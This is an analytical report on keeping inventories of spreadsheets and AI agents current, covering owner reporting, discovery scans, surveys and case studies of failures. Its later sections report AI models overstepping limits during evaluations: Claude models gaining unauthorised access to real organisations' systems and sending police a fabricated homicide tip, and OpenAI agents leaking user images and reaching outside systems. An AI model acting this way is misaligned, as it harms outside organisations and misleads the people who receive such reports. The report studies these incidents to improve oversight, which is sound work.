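Turner mentions receiving retirements and changes of owner in response to the monthly requests. These are the two changes in the table that are easy to report and leave the person reporting them with less to do. To report a new application or a substantial change, an owner had to complete the full risk assessment. The many new entries from accounting operations in spring 2019 all had blue or green ratings, so listing them did not commit the team to any repairs. This pattern is what one would expect if owners report the changes that suit them, but Turner does not say how many corrections of each kind he received, and substantial changes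 may have been rare.

The developer who added the sending tool to the imaginary insurer's letter assistant had a similar reason to keep quiet. Reporting the change could lead to a new risk review, which would delay a feature the customer service team had been waiting for.

Incentives only partly explain the omissions. Chambers and Hamill stress that these were not necessarily sinister. A manager with every reason to be honest can still forget a spreadsheet that has been part of the month-end routine for nine years. Listing the department's reports and asking where each figure comes from might help that manager remember it, whereas punishing omissions would not.

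### Comparing the remedies

Letting owners edit the inventory, as the energy company did, makes reporting quicker. It should help most with small corrections, such as a new location or owner, which people might not report if they had to contact the keeper. It does little to reduce the larger burdens that follow from listing a critical application. It also lets an owner lower an application's rating unchecked unless the keeper reviews such changes. The energy company's monitoring teams may have reviewed them, but Lemon and Ferguson don't describe the teams' work in any detail.

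Making line managers accountable puts the duty on someone who knows the work and has authority over the people doing it. The international bank tried this, but few of its managers felt responsible. The energy company's version seems more promising because managers could see what the inventory already contained for their own processes. Noticing that something is missing from a list is usually easier than writing the list from memory. A manager who sees four spreadsheets listed for the quarterly accounts may remember a fifth. Of the remedies here that rely on people's own reports, the energy company's has the best chance of catching an unlisted item.

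AIB Capital Markets planned a stronger form of accountability, a new policy under which a business area would need permission from operational risk before developing critical applications. The decision would depend partly on the area's technical skills. The international bank's policy also required managers to consult the head of IT about new applications, so that each one would go on the inventory from the start. Rules like these give the inventory's keeper early notice if people know in advance that what they are building will be critical, but many spreadsheets become critical later, when nobody is asking for permission.

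Regular prompts also help because people forget to update their entries. Wesleyan's monthly requests spread the work over the year and kept each message short. *Financial modelling in government* (2022), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, found that government departments updated their lists of critical models, financial and otherwise, on different schedules. The business department asked its analysts for information every month and updated every model's entry at least once a quarter. The Treasury updated its list every six months and the tax authority once a year. The education department told the auditors that its analysts updated entries almost as soon as something changed. Frequent updates should catch errors sooner, but the auditors did not test which schedule produced the most accurate list.

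Prompting owners for updates can also become a formality. At Wesleyan, the easiest answer was that nothing had changed, because an owner who reported a substantial change had to fill in a form, while one who confirmed that an application was in use and fit for purpose heard nothing more about it for a year.

Access reviews, in which managers regularly check whether employees still need their access to company systems, show how badly periodic checks can work. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites a real case in which reviewers revoked only 1.2% of the permissions they examined. Ten experts interviewed for the study estimated that about 23% of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations are excessive. The first figure comes from a single case and the second is a general estimate, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large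 enough to suggest that reviewers approve many permissions that nobody needs. The study lists likely reasons, including the number of decisions, the obscure names of many permissions, and frequent requests that have little to do with a manager's main job.

The design of the review request also affects the answers. Baumer and colleagues had 102 participants, mostly students, review permissions in a fictional marketing department. Some saw a form with "accept" already selected for every permission, some saw "reject", and others saw no preselected answer. The preselected answers significantly changed how participants decided, but the researchers concluded that improving the overall quality of the decisions would take more than changing these answers. An inventory keeper who sends owners a list with "still in use" already ticked can expect to get most of it back unchanged. Asking for the date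 someone last used the file would make it harder to answer automatically.

Audit sanctions are the most forceful of the remedies. Chambers and Hamill thought that a manual inventory could work only if the threat of action by internal audit made managers comply. Wesleyan's experience seems to suggest the opposite, since departments there most wanted to avoid attention from internal audit. But the international bank wanted to penalise managers who failed to declare an application, whereas a department at Wesleyan attracted attention by declaring one and admitting that it had a weakness.

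Turner softened this by encouraging departments to improve their controls before they needed an entry on the risk register. That gave owners a good reason to make repairs, but also a reason to answer generously, because the rating came from their own assessment. Data governance staff could challenge an answer that looked wrong, but they knew much less about the application than its owner.

A firm could avoid much of this conflict by promising that nobody will get into trouble for declaring an application with problems, allowing a realistic time to fix them, and penalising only owners who fail to declare important applications. For the threat to be credible, auditors would need a way to find undeclared applications without relying on the owners, such as tip-offs, discovery scans or tracing the figures in a report back to their source. None of the four firms describes exactly this arrangement,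 so its merits can only be inferred.

Grudin was doubtful about ordering people to do extra work. He argued that organisations rewrite job descriptions for a major computer system but won't do so for every application. He preferred to make sure that everyone who contributes gets something back, and to reduce the work as far as possible. The case reports contain some support for this. Chambers and Hamill got the most cooperation when they offered help with productivity along with warnings about risk, and more than 70 people came to their Excel training sessions. The eager manager at Wesleyan wanted a new system. Owners would have more reason to keep an entry accurate if it entitled them to something they valued, such as a trained substitute who could repair the spreadsheet, or higher priority for IT work.

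Of these remedies, prompts and easy editing look like the cheapest way to keep existing entries accurate. They work poorly for unlisted items, which somebody other than the owner has to look for. All of these remedies also need a keeper with a budget and senior support, and the cases are consistent with Chambers and Hamill on this point. Executives backed the work at Wesleyan and the energy company, AIB Capital Markets created a permanent post, and the international bank's project ended when its executives changed.

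### What independent checks can add

The accounts from these four organisations agree, but people involved in the projects wrote all of them. Even if they described everything honestly, they may not have known how many applications they had missed. Companies whose inventories fell out of use also have little reason to publish, which makes the international bank's frank account unusually valuable.

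Another problem is that Turner wrote within months of the first monthly requests, when the process was new and executives were still paying attention. He warned against wasting the momentum in later years. An inventory that looked healthy at that stage could easily be badly out of date three years later. The published accounts from AIB Capital Markets and the energy company end similarly early.

A single case also cannot show which measure made the difference. Grudin observed that it is easier to establish whether group software succeeded than why, because training, management support and the mix of people all affect the result. Wesleyan had an approachable keeper, a supportive chief operating officer and monthly prompts, so another insurer that copied only the prompts might benefit much less from them.

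The National Audit Office, which had no stake in the inventories it examined, covered 17 central government departments in its 2021 survey. All 17 said they had a register of critical models, and together they listed 962. The auditors then checked which registers were public. A 2013 government review had published a list of critical models across most departments and recommended that each department confirm every year that it had an up-to-date public list. By the time of the audit, only nine departments had republished their lists, and only four of those had done so since January 2017.

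A department may maintain its internal register carefully and never publish it, so an old public list does not prove that the internal one is out of date. The auditors' findings on the models themselves are more concerning. In one department's accounts for 2020–21, they found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two forecasting models. The modelling teams had reviewed the calculations, but nobody independent had verified them. The department corrected the errors before it published its accounts.

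An auditor could check a firm's inventory in a similar way without examining every file. The auditor might choose 50 figures from recent management reports, trace each one back to the spreadsheets that produced it, and count how many of those spreadsheets are on the inventory with the right owner. Repeating the count a year later would show whether the inventory was getting better or worse. None of the four case reports includes a count like this.

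## What automatic scans and surveys find

A discovery scan can find a spreadsheet that its owner forgot or chose not to report. Banks and insurers were using such scans by 2008, and security companies now sell scans that look for AI agents. Companies that sell these products also publish many of the figures on how much firms leave off their inventories.

### How a spreadsheet scan works

Perry (2008), in *Automating Spreadsheet Discovery & Risk Assessment*, sets out the procedure. Perry worked for Prodiance, a company that sold scanning software, and its chief executive wrote *Managing Critical Spreadsheets in a Compliant Environment*. Between them, the two papers describe roughly these steps:

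1. The inventory keeper decides where to search. Perry recommends including shared drives, document repositories and employees' own computers.
2. The software searches these places for spreadsheets, including compressed files and files with a wrong or missing extension.
3. The keeper can narrow the search, for example to file names known to be important or to files that someone changed while the company was closing its accounts.
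4. For each file, the software records metadata, such as its location and the date of the last change. It also examines the contents and counts formulas, errors, macros and hidden sheets.
5. The software follows links between files. If a spreadsheet is critical, Perry treats every spreadsheet that feeds data into it as critical too.
6. The software scores each file for materiality and complexity, and combines the two scores into a level of risk.
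7. Managers and auditors receive a report by email and decide what to do about the riskiest files. The software repeats the whole process every week or month.

The scores come from simple rules. In Perry's example, a spreadsheet gets 10 materiality points if a cell contains the word "Income", and another 80 if it contains an amount above $5 million. A file that meets both conditions scores 90 and counts as critical. A file gets 75 complexity points if it has more than one formula error, 10 if it has invisible cells and 10 if it has a password. A critical spreadsheet needs only intermediate complexity to count as high risk.

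These rules are illustrative, and a firm could write better ones, but with any rule of this kind it would have to infer a file's importance from its contents. An old copy of the accounts saved for reference would score as highly as the version in use. The storm-damage spreadsheet at the imaginary insurer would score nothing for materiality until its total passed $5 million, even if finance relied on it.

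Links are a better guide because they show that one file depends on another. But finance copies the storm-damage total into its report by hand, so the software has no link to follow. Links also break when someone moves a file, and Prodiance offered another tool to fix that.

A weekly scan can miss a change for up to seven days. *Development and Experimentation of a Software Tool for Identifying High Risk Spreadsheets* (2016) describes a research tool that scores files on their importance, use and complexity. The paper proposes alerting management whenever someone saves or modifies a high-risk spreadsheet. These alerts would be faster than waiting for the next scan, but they would not cover a file that became important while its score was still low.

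### The work left after a scan

A scan of a large company can return hundreds of thousands of spreadsheets, most of which do not belong on an inventory. The consultancy RiskSpan, in an undated article on building inventories, recommends sorting them into models, EUC applications and irrelevant files, such as leave schedules and fantasy football standings. It observes that more automated searches create more manual sorting. Wesleyan decided not to scan for much the same reason.

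Suppose a firm has 200,000 spreadsheets and its staff create or change 1% of them each week. A weekly scan would report 2,000 files. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take 333 hours, a full-time week for about nine people. If the keeper checks only the 5% with the highest scores, the work falls to about 17 hours. Scoring makes a weekly scan practical, but leaves the other 1,900 files unchecked.

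Even when someone does check a file, the software can't supply everything the inventory needs. A last-change date does not show whether people still use the results, since a table of insurance rates may go unchanged for years while staff consult it every day. Formulas also don't show whether anyone has tested them. In the pilots at Wesleyan, Turner found that the most common reason an application kept its amber rating after some quick repairs was a lack of evidence of testing. Someone had to ask the department for that evidence.

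RiskSpan recommends combining scans with tracing the figures in important reports back to their sources. Tracing would find the storm-damage spreadsheet, because somebody in finance would have to explain where the total came from. But tracing is slow. In RiskSpan's example, a forecast of the cash a bank needs for new loans might depend on half a dozen EUC applications run by different people. An organisation could sensibly trace the figures in a few important reports and use scans to look for everything else.

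### The 18,000 agents at one company

In August 2026 an unnamed Fortune 500 customer of the security company CrowdStrike turned on a scan for AI agents. The customer had approved 300 agents, but on the first day the scan found 18,000 active on its endpoints (laptops and similar devices). CrowdStrike's president opened his keynote at the company's September conference with these figures, according to *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026).

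The count of 18,000 agents probably includes many copies of the same products. Columbus reports that it included Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Kiro, which are coding tools that thousands of employees might each install. CrowdStrike does not define, in its published accounts, what it counted as one agent. It is possible that 17,700 agents were running without permission, but only if both figures count the same thing.

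An earlier figure supports this. In a March press release, CrowdStrike (2026) reported more than 1,800 distinct AI applications across all its customers' devices and nearly 160 million instances of them, or about 89,000 instances per application. An agent is not quite the same as an application, and employees can build their own agents, but it would be surprising if one customer had ten times as many different products as CrowdStrike had found at all its customers five months earlier.

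It is less clear what the 300 approvals covered, because companies often approve a tool once for many people. CrowdStrike (2026) explains in its blog post on Falcon Guardian, the product that includes the scan, that a company can define which "agent types" may run on its devices and block the others, which is a simple form of registration gate. If the customer had approved 300 types, an average of 60 copies of each would account for all 18,000 agents, and there might be no unapproved ones. If it had approved 300 individual copies, the other 17,700 would lack approval. Columbus asked how many of the agents were shadow AI, meaning AI outside the organisation's view or control, but CrowdStrike would not say.

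For the imaginary insurer, the result of a scan depends heavily on whether it counts types of agent or running copies. Suppose it has approved three types, and a scan finds 1,000 running copies of ten types. The three approved types account for 900 of the copies, and the other seven account for 100.

| Comparison | Figures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All copies found, against types approved | 1,000 to 3 | 333 to 1 |
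| Types found, against types approved | 10 to 3 | 3.3 to 1 |
| All copies found, against copies of approved types | 1,000 to 900 | 1.1 to 1 |

The insurer has the same agents on the same laptops in every row. Its inventory is missing seven types of agent, which someone should look into, but the ratio of 333 to 1 doesn't show that. The customer's own ratio of 60 to 1 may be just as uninformative.

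Even so, the number of copies is worth knowing. The insurer might have approved a coding tool for its developers, who use it on test data. An inventory that lists only types would not show an unapproved copy of that tool on a claims handler's laptop, with access to customers' medical details.

CrowdStrike also puts the number of agents at roughly 90 per employee. Columbus says CrowdStrike attributed this figure to outside research that it did not identify. At that rate, a company with 18,000 agents would have only 200 employees, which is tiny for the Fortune 500. The two figures must come from counting different things, looking in different places, or both.

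### What an agent scan adds

An agent scan can collect some facts that a spreadsheet scan cannot. In its launch press release, CrowdStrike (2026) describes a live inventory that lists running and dormant agents and who deployed each one. For supported agents, the software can also link a user's instructions to the tools the agent used and the actions that followed.

| What the keeper needs to know | Spreadsheet scan | Agent scan on devices |
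|---|---|---|
| Whether the item exists | Yes, if the scan can reach the file | Yes, if the software supports the agent and device |
| Whether it is in use | Date of last change only | Whether it is running or dormant |
| Who is responsible for it | An account name | The person who deployed it, and its users |
| What it does | Formulas and links | Instructions, tools and actions |
| How much the business depends on it | No | No |

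Records of use are the biggest improvement. If an agent has not been used for three months, the keeper has good reason to ask whether its entry is obsolete. Records of tools could also help the keeper find changes that nobody reports. For example, a scan that covers the imaginary insurer's letter assistant could detect its new sending tool before anyone updated the entry.

The person who deployed an agent may still not be its owner. Agents usually run with their creator's permissions, according to Elsayed and Jones. A healthcare professional they interviewed worried that someone with access to patient records could build an agent and share it with a colleague without that access. The keeper would get the creator's name from the scan, but the creator may not know what the colleague now uses the agent for.

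With automatic scans too, people have to supply a system's purpose and importance. In an interview for Villamil (2026), *Blast radius shrinks with CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian*, CrowdStrike's chief product officer acknowledged that only a customer would know how critical an asset is to its business, despite having a reason to make the software sound complete. The industry analyst Montenegro (2026), in *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution*, makes a related point about permission. Software that watches an agent run cannot work out what the agent was supposed to do if nobody recorded it.

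A scan also covers only some of the places where agents run. In November 2026 CrowdStrike's product page still listed the discovery of agents in cloud workloads (software that companies run on rented servers) as "coming soon". CrowdStrike offers separate discovery for agents in some hosted services, such as Microsoft Copilot and Salesforce Agentforce. The insurer's letter assistant runs on its provider's servers, so a scan of staff laptops might show only that the claims system was open. A keeper who treated that scan as complete would be wrong about one of the insurer's riskiest agents.

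### What the surveys asked

Scans of single companies cannot show how common the problem is. Surveys cover more organisations, but they usually record what people believe about their inventories, or about controls in general.

Prodiance ran webcasts on spreadsheet control with the consultancy Jefferson Wells in 2007 and 2008, and polled the people who attended. Perry reports that 83% thought proper controls on critical spreadsheets were very important, while only 8% thought most organisations had adequate ones. Thousands of finance and audit executives attended, but people who choose to watch such a webcast are probably more worried about spreadsheet control than their colleagues. The 8% is also an opinion about other organisations, which the respondents had no way to inspect.

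ClusterSeven's *End User Computing Risk Widely Recognised, Yet UK Organisations Lacking Controls* (2016) reports a similar gap between concern and action. ClusterSeven commissioned a survey of nearly 160 UK professionals in internal audit, finance, compliance and risk management. Of these, 88% acknowledged that spreadsheets and other end user computing (EUC) applications posed risks, but only 24% enforced manual controls, and fewer still had automated checks. Almost half expected an EUC error to cause financial or reputational loss within two years.

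Acknowledging a risk takes no effort, so the 88% is unsurprising. The 24% is more informative, although "manual controls" could mean anything from a password to a full independent review. With so few respondents, the true figure could easily be seven percentage points higher or lower, even if ClusterSeven had chosen them at random. The announcement gives no figure for inventories, and one can't be inferred from the 24%, because a company could have an excellent list of its spreadsheets and enforce no controls on them, or carefully check the spreadsheets it knows about without listing them.

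The IBM Institute for Business Value's *AI in motion* (2026) surveyed 1,006 senior executives responsible for AI strategy, delivery or governance in 20 countries in late 2025 and early 2026. Only 27% of their organisations knew where their AI was in use, and 18% kept an AI inventory. The Dubai Future Foundation, a government body that promotes new technology, collaborated on the survey.

The 18% is hard to interpret because the report describes the inventory as "complete" in one place and "current" in another, and it does not print the survey question. A complete inventory includes every agent in use but may also list fifty that nobody uses any more, while a current one has only accurate entries but may be missing forty agents. The survey does not show which of these problems is more common.

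Executives are also poorly placed to judge whether their inventories are complete, because they cannot see what is unlisted, so some of the 18% may be mistaken. Many of the other 82% could have an incomplete or outdated inventory rather than none at all.

In a separate survey, IBM (2026) questioned 2,000 senior technology executives. Two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers reported being accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. If such an executive is an agent's listed owner, a promptly submitted attestation may show only that the executive has heard of no changes.

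Elsayed and Jones based their finding that an agent inventory should come first mainly on ten interviews. One practitioner told them, "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex." They also had survey answers from 370 executives involved in AI governance, but the results they report are about other measures. About 80% rated automatic safeguards that block agents as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of records of an agent's reasoning and sources.

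Elsayed and Jones thank Credo AI's governance experts for sharing their time and views, so some of the people interviewed may have been the researchers' colleagues. But the advice also has support from Andrew Obadiaru, a former auditor who now heads security at Cobalt, a testing firm that Columbus describes as independent of the vendors he covered. Obadiaru told Columbus that a company should first identify its agents and then map what each one has permission to do.

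### Commercial interests and the claim of a sustainable inventory

Most of these figures come from companies that profit if firms worry about their inventories. In a later announcement, ClusterSeven says its products give firms oversight of their spreadsheets. IBM sells AI governance software, and *AI in motion* recommends the kind of platform IBM offers. CrowdStrike sells the scan that produced its figure.

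This doesn't mean that anyone invented the numbers. A security company with software on millions of devices can see things that no academic researcher can. The greater risk is selection. CrowdStrike chose one of its many customers for its opening slide, and a company with 400 agents and 300 approvals would have been a less striking example.

In IBM's report, companies with many AI systems and little visibility into them also reported a 22% smaller effect of AI on revenue than companies with better oversight. Executives supplied all the information for this comparison, and a well-run company might have good oversight and good results for other reasons. The finding is therefore weak evidence that building an inventory would raise revenue.

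Inventories almost certainly miss some items, because people with no scanner to sell have found unlisted ones too, as Chambers and Hamill did at their bank. How many they miss is much less certain. An independent team could help by hiding a known set of spreadsheets and agents in a company's systems, then publishing how many each product found and how many irrelevant items it rated as high risk.

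Perry makes the strongest claim for scanning. He argues that an inventory built without technology tends to be a one-off project that soon goes out of date, whereas automation makes it a "sustainable business process". He estimates that software cuts the initial work from two or three months to two or three days, and that repeated scans keep the inventory "always current". He writes that several leading banks and insurers had used the method with great success, but he does not name them or report how accurate their inventories were a year later.

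The time saving is believable for the search itself, because software can look through a shared drive far faster than a person can. Repeated scans should also keep locations, dates and formula counts up to date, but only those fields would be current. After M. Doyle's move, for example, every scan would confirm the flood claims calculator's location and leave the wrong owner listed.

A scan would be more useful if it led to a short question for someone who knows the work. When the software finds a new spreadsheet or agent, it could create a draft entry and prompt the person who last changed the item to say what it is for and who relies on it. That person could answer in an online inventory like the one Lemon and Ferguson describe. This is easier than filling in a blank form, and the inventory's keeper can see who has not replied.

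The arrangement depends on people knowing about the scan. Perry suggests that the scanning software could run on employees' computers without their noticing, which might find more files. But staff who discovered a hidden scan might be less willing to explain what the files were for, and the keeper needs those explanations. The international bank also never settled who would run the software, pay for it and follow up unanswered questions.

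## Whether missing or outdated records contributed to losses and incidents

An unlisted spreadsheet or agent may never do any harm. One way to test whether poor records matter is to ask whether a current inventory would have changed the outcome of failures that regulators, companies or reporters have described in detail. A current inventory here means one that lists every relevant item and describes it correctly. Two of the failures below happened at banks that relied on spreadsheets, and the others at the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI.

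### Lists, approval records and activity logs

People investigating a failure may need three kinds of record, which are easy to confuse. An inventory lists what exists. An approval record describes an item's condition when someone approved it, including limits on its use and any work still to do. An activity log records what the item did.

Suppose that in November a customer of the imaginary insurer complains about a wrong letter, which the letter assistant sent using the tool a developer added in October.

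| Record | What it contains | What the insurer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The assistant exists, and S. Whitlock owns it | Whom to ask |
| Approval record | In July, Whitlock approved an assistant that drafts letters for staff to send | The assistant now does something nobody approved |
| Activity log | Every letter the assistant sent, with the date and recipient | Which other customers may have received wrong letters |

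An inventory entry can include the approved condition, as the autonomy field does in the assistant's sample entry. If the developer updates that field from "Staff read and send every letter" to "Sends letters itself", the entry becomes accurate, but the insurer can no longer see that Whitlock approved something else. To know both facts, the insurer has to keep the old value and its date.

### JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss

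In 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The office mainly invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014) summarises the findings of the bank's own task force and a US Senate investigation.

The office measured its risk partly by value at risk, an estimate of the most that a portfolio is likely to lose over a set period, such as a day. In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit on this measure for four days in a row, and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. On 30 January it switched to a new model, which appeared to halve the figure immediately. The bank later found formula and operational errors in the new model and went back to the old one.

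When the bank reviewed the new model, an internal group found that staff calculated value at risk on spreadsheets, a process it considered "error prone", according to the task force's report of January 2013. The bank approved the model anyway and committed to automating the calculations, but it never upgraded its systems to do so. The OCC, the bank's main regulator, later called the implementation "shocking", according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate investigation.

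Listing the model in an inventory would therefore have made little difference. The people who reviewed it already knew that it existed and ran on spreadsheets, and that this was a weakness. US guidance had recommended model inventories since the previous April, but an entry for this model could have been correct in every field even though the model's formulas were wrong.

The failure was in the approval record, or at least in how the bank used it. Someone needed to check whether the automation had happened and stop the model if it had not. An inventory entry could have helped by giving the approval an end date, like the expiry date on the letter assistant, but the date would have had to be early. The bank had acknowledged by 10 May that the model was inadequate, so a six-month deadline would have come after most of the damage.

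A working model would have given the bank another warning, but that might not have stopped the traders. Zeissler and colleagues report that the traders and their managers disregarded several other measures of risk in the same quarter. Another model's estimate that losses could reach $6.3 billion was almost exactly right, but a risk manager dismissed it as "garbage" (Insider Monkey's summary). Between the end of 2011 and the end of March 2012, the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion, measured by the net amount of debt the contracts covered.

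Anyone comparing records from different dates could also miss the temporary model. In December 2012 the bank's chief financial officer told the US securities regulator that the bank had reversed this "interim change" before it filed its quarterly report in May. He argued there was therefore no model change to disclose, according to a news report quoted by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. An inventory keeper comparing the entries for early January and mid-May could have made the same mistake in good faith, because the same model would have been in use on both dates. The inventory would need a dated history of each entry to show the temporary change.

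### Metro Bank's 2021 fine

In December 2021 the PRA, the UK's bank supervisor, fined Metro Bank £5,376,000 for inaccurate reports about its capital. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2021) gives more complicated reasons than Comsure's *Spreadsheet Risk Triggers £5 Million Fine for UK Metro Bank* (2022), which blames "uncontrolled spreadsheets".

Banks give each loan a weight according to its risk, and hold capital in proportion to the weighted total. A £100 million loan with a weight of 50% counts as £50 million. European rules set a weight of 50% for certain loans secured on commercial property, but the PRA required 100% unless past losses on such loans were low enough. Metro Bank overlooked this and used 50%. It also used 35% or less for some loans to professional landlords that needed 100%. Correcting these and some smaller errors in January 2019 added about £900 million to the weighted total.

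The central mistake was therefore a misreading of the rules. The PRA's criticisms of spreadsheets concern how the bank recorded its decisions and checked its work:

- Where staff wrote down their interpretation of a rule at all, they did so inside spreadsheets and working papers, which colleagues could not readily find.
- The calculation remained largely manual and depended on a few people who knew the spreadsheets.
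- Checks on the data were manual too, and required staff to combine many sources in spreadsheets.

The PRA makes no finding about an inventory of spreadsheets, but a consultancy that examined the calculation in late 2018 reported that the bank had no central document setting out how it interpreted the rules. Its interpretations were scattered among spreadsheets, emails and presentations. The consultants concluded that it was "virtually impossible to evidence the integrity" of the calculation.

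With a current inventory, Metro Bank could have found those spreadsheets sooner and seen how few people understood them. It would still have used the 50% figure, because listing a spreadsheet correctly does not correct the rule inside it. The bank mainly lacked a record of approvals, and often there were none to record because, for much of the period, it had no consistent process for reviewing or approving interpretations.

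A central record might have listed the weight, the rule it came from, the person who approved it and the date. A reader could then have noticed that the entry cited only the European regulation, but would have needed to know the PRA's rules to see the problem. Metro Bank's internal auditors looked at the same loans in 2017 and described the 50% weight as "prudent" because they had checked the European regulation but not the PRA's rulebook.

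The PRA also warns firms against relying too much on checks for unusual changes over time. Such checks miss a figure that has always been wrong in the same way. Attestation has a similar weakness, because an owner can correctly confirm each year that nothing has changed in an entry that was wrong from the beginning.

Metro Bank's experience also shows how much work it can take to add a missing field later. In April 2017 the reporting team knew it had to identify another group of commercial property loans, but the bank's systems did not record enough to distinguish them. The bank added a field for new loans, but the managers responsible for each customer had to classify existing loans by hand, in several rounds over a number of months. An inventory keeper who decides in 2028 to record which base model each agent uses could face the same task, and it would be harder if some of the people who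 knew had left.

### Anthropic's search of its test transcripts

Anthropic keeps transcripts of the tests it runs on its Claude models, which are activity logs of what each model wrote and did. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had accessed the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into a simulated computer system. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates:

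| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops all cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It identifies three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems |
| 27 July | It notifies its testing partner and the three organisations |
| 30 July | It publishes its report |

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the incidents within about a day, which it could hardly have done without good logs. But the earliest incident dated from April, so some of the evidence had existed for about three months before anyone acted on it. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

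Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the partner's test machines connected to the internet, and neither company knew. If Anthropic had kept an inventory of its test environments, the entries would probably have contained the same error, because whoever wrote them would also have believed the machines were offline. An entry would have helped only if someone had tested the connection before writing it.

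The July review turned out to be incomplete. Anthropic had searched the transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the search missed a set from other tests that also had internet access. Anthropic had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on AI agents for the search. In September, it explained that it had found the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. One of those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

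Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

In this part of the case, Anthropic lacked a reliable list of every test with internet access. It had the log of the January incident all along, but did not know in July that it needed to search that log. An accurate list would not have prevented the incident, but it could well have allowed Anthropic to find it in July along with the others, and might have made the much larger search unnecessary. This is an inference, because Anthropic does not explain exactly why the first search missed these transcripts. It is still the clearest example among the cases here of a better list making a difference,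 although Anthropic would probably have found the incident only a few weeks earlier.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further problems, including cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that Anthropic had asked the model to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

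A Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip on 18 July. Police flagged the tip as spam and did not pass it on for investigation. They still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The public learned of the tip almost twelve weeks after it was sent.

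Anthropic could quote the message word for word in October, so it clearly had a log. Nothing suggests that it had lost track of the model or the test. Listing both in the inventory, with the right owner, would not have stopped the tip from reaching the police.

The approved condition was less clear. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Whoever approved the test had apparently not decided whether the model could send a message to a stranger. A question on the inventory form about which outside systems the model could write to might have raised the issue, because the correct answer would have been almost any public website with a form.

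Such an answer should lead to closer monitoring, since nobody could list the affected organisations beforehand. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion, as it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such actions. This addresses the actual weakness in its records, which was that it had a log but did not act on it for about two months.

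### OpenAI's search for what its agents did

OpenAI's review took much longer than Anthropic's. On 25 September, two months after disclosing the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was still trying to establish the full extent of what its agents had done, according to two people briefed on the matter who were cited by Reuters (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*).

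The same day, OpenAI said its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, but it declined to say when the agents had posted them. It expected the review to take months (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*). By early October, it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

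OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). A single computer reading one gigabyte per second would need about 19 months to read it all. OpenAI has many computers, so reading the data is probably easier and faster than deciding which of the recorded actions were unauthorised and whom they affected.

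OpenAI had so much data that it evidently did not lack activity logs in general, though it may have lacked particular ones. It may have had no list of which agents had internet access and when, so it may not have known which data to read first. Or it may have had a good list and decided to check everything anyway, as Anthropic did after its first search failed. OpenAI's refusal to give a date for the images fits either explanation, since a company may know a date and prefer not to publish it. The public reports do not show which record, if any, was missing.

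The other two records make a log easier to use. Suppose the imaginary insurer's letter assistant handles 200 letters per working day, and the customer complains 15 working days after the developer added the sending tool. If the insurer recorded the date of that change, it can check the 3,000 letters written since then. Without the date, it would have to go back about 75 working days, or 15,000 letters, to July, when someone last confirmed that staff sent every letter. If the assistant were not on the inventory, the insurer might first have to work out which of its systems had written the letter.

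For OpenAI, a current inventory would probably not have stopped the agents, but it might have shortened the search and let the company warn some of those organisations earlier. An organisation that learns in October about something that happened in July may already have deleted the logs needed to check what the agent did.

### How the failures came to light

The time between the start of a failure and its discovery varied widely. OpenAI has not published enough dates to include it here.

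| Failure | Began | Discovered | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's faulty risk model | 30 January 2012 | By 10 May 2012 | Up to about three months |
| Metro Bank's 50% weight | By May 2016 | By 31 May 2018 | At least two years |
| Earliest incident in Anthropic's July report | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About three months |
| Incident that Anthropic's first search missed | January 2026 | August or early September 2026 | Roughly seven months |
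| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | Exact date not public | About two months, including the time taken to report it |

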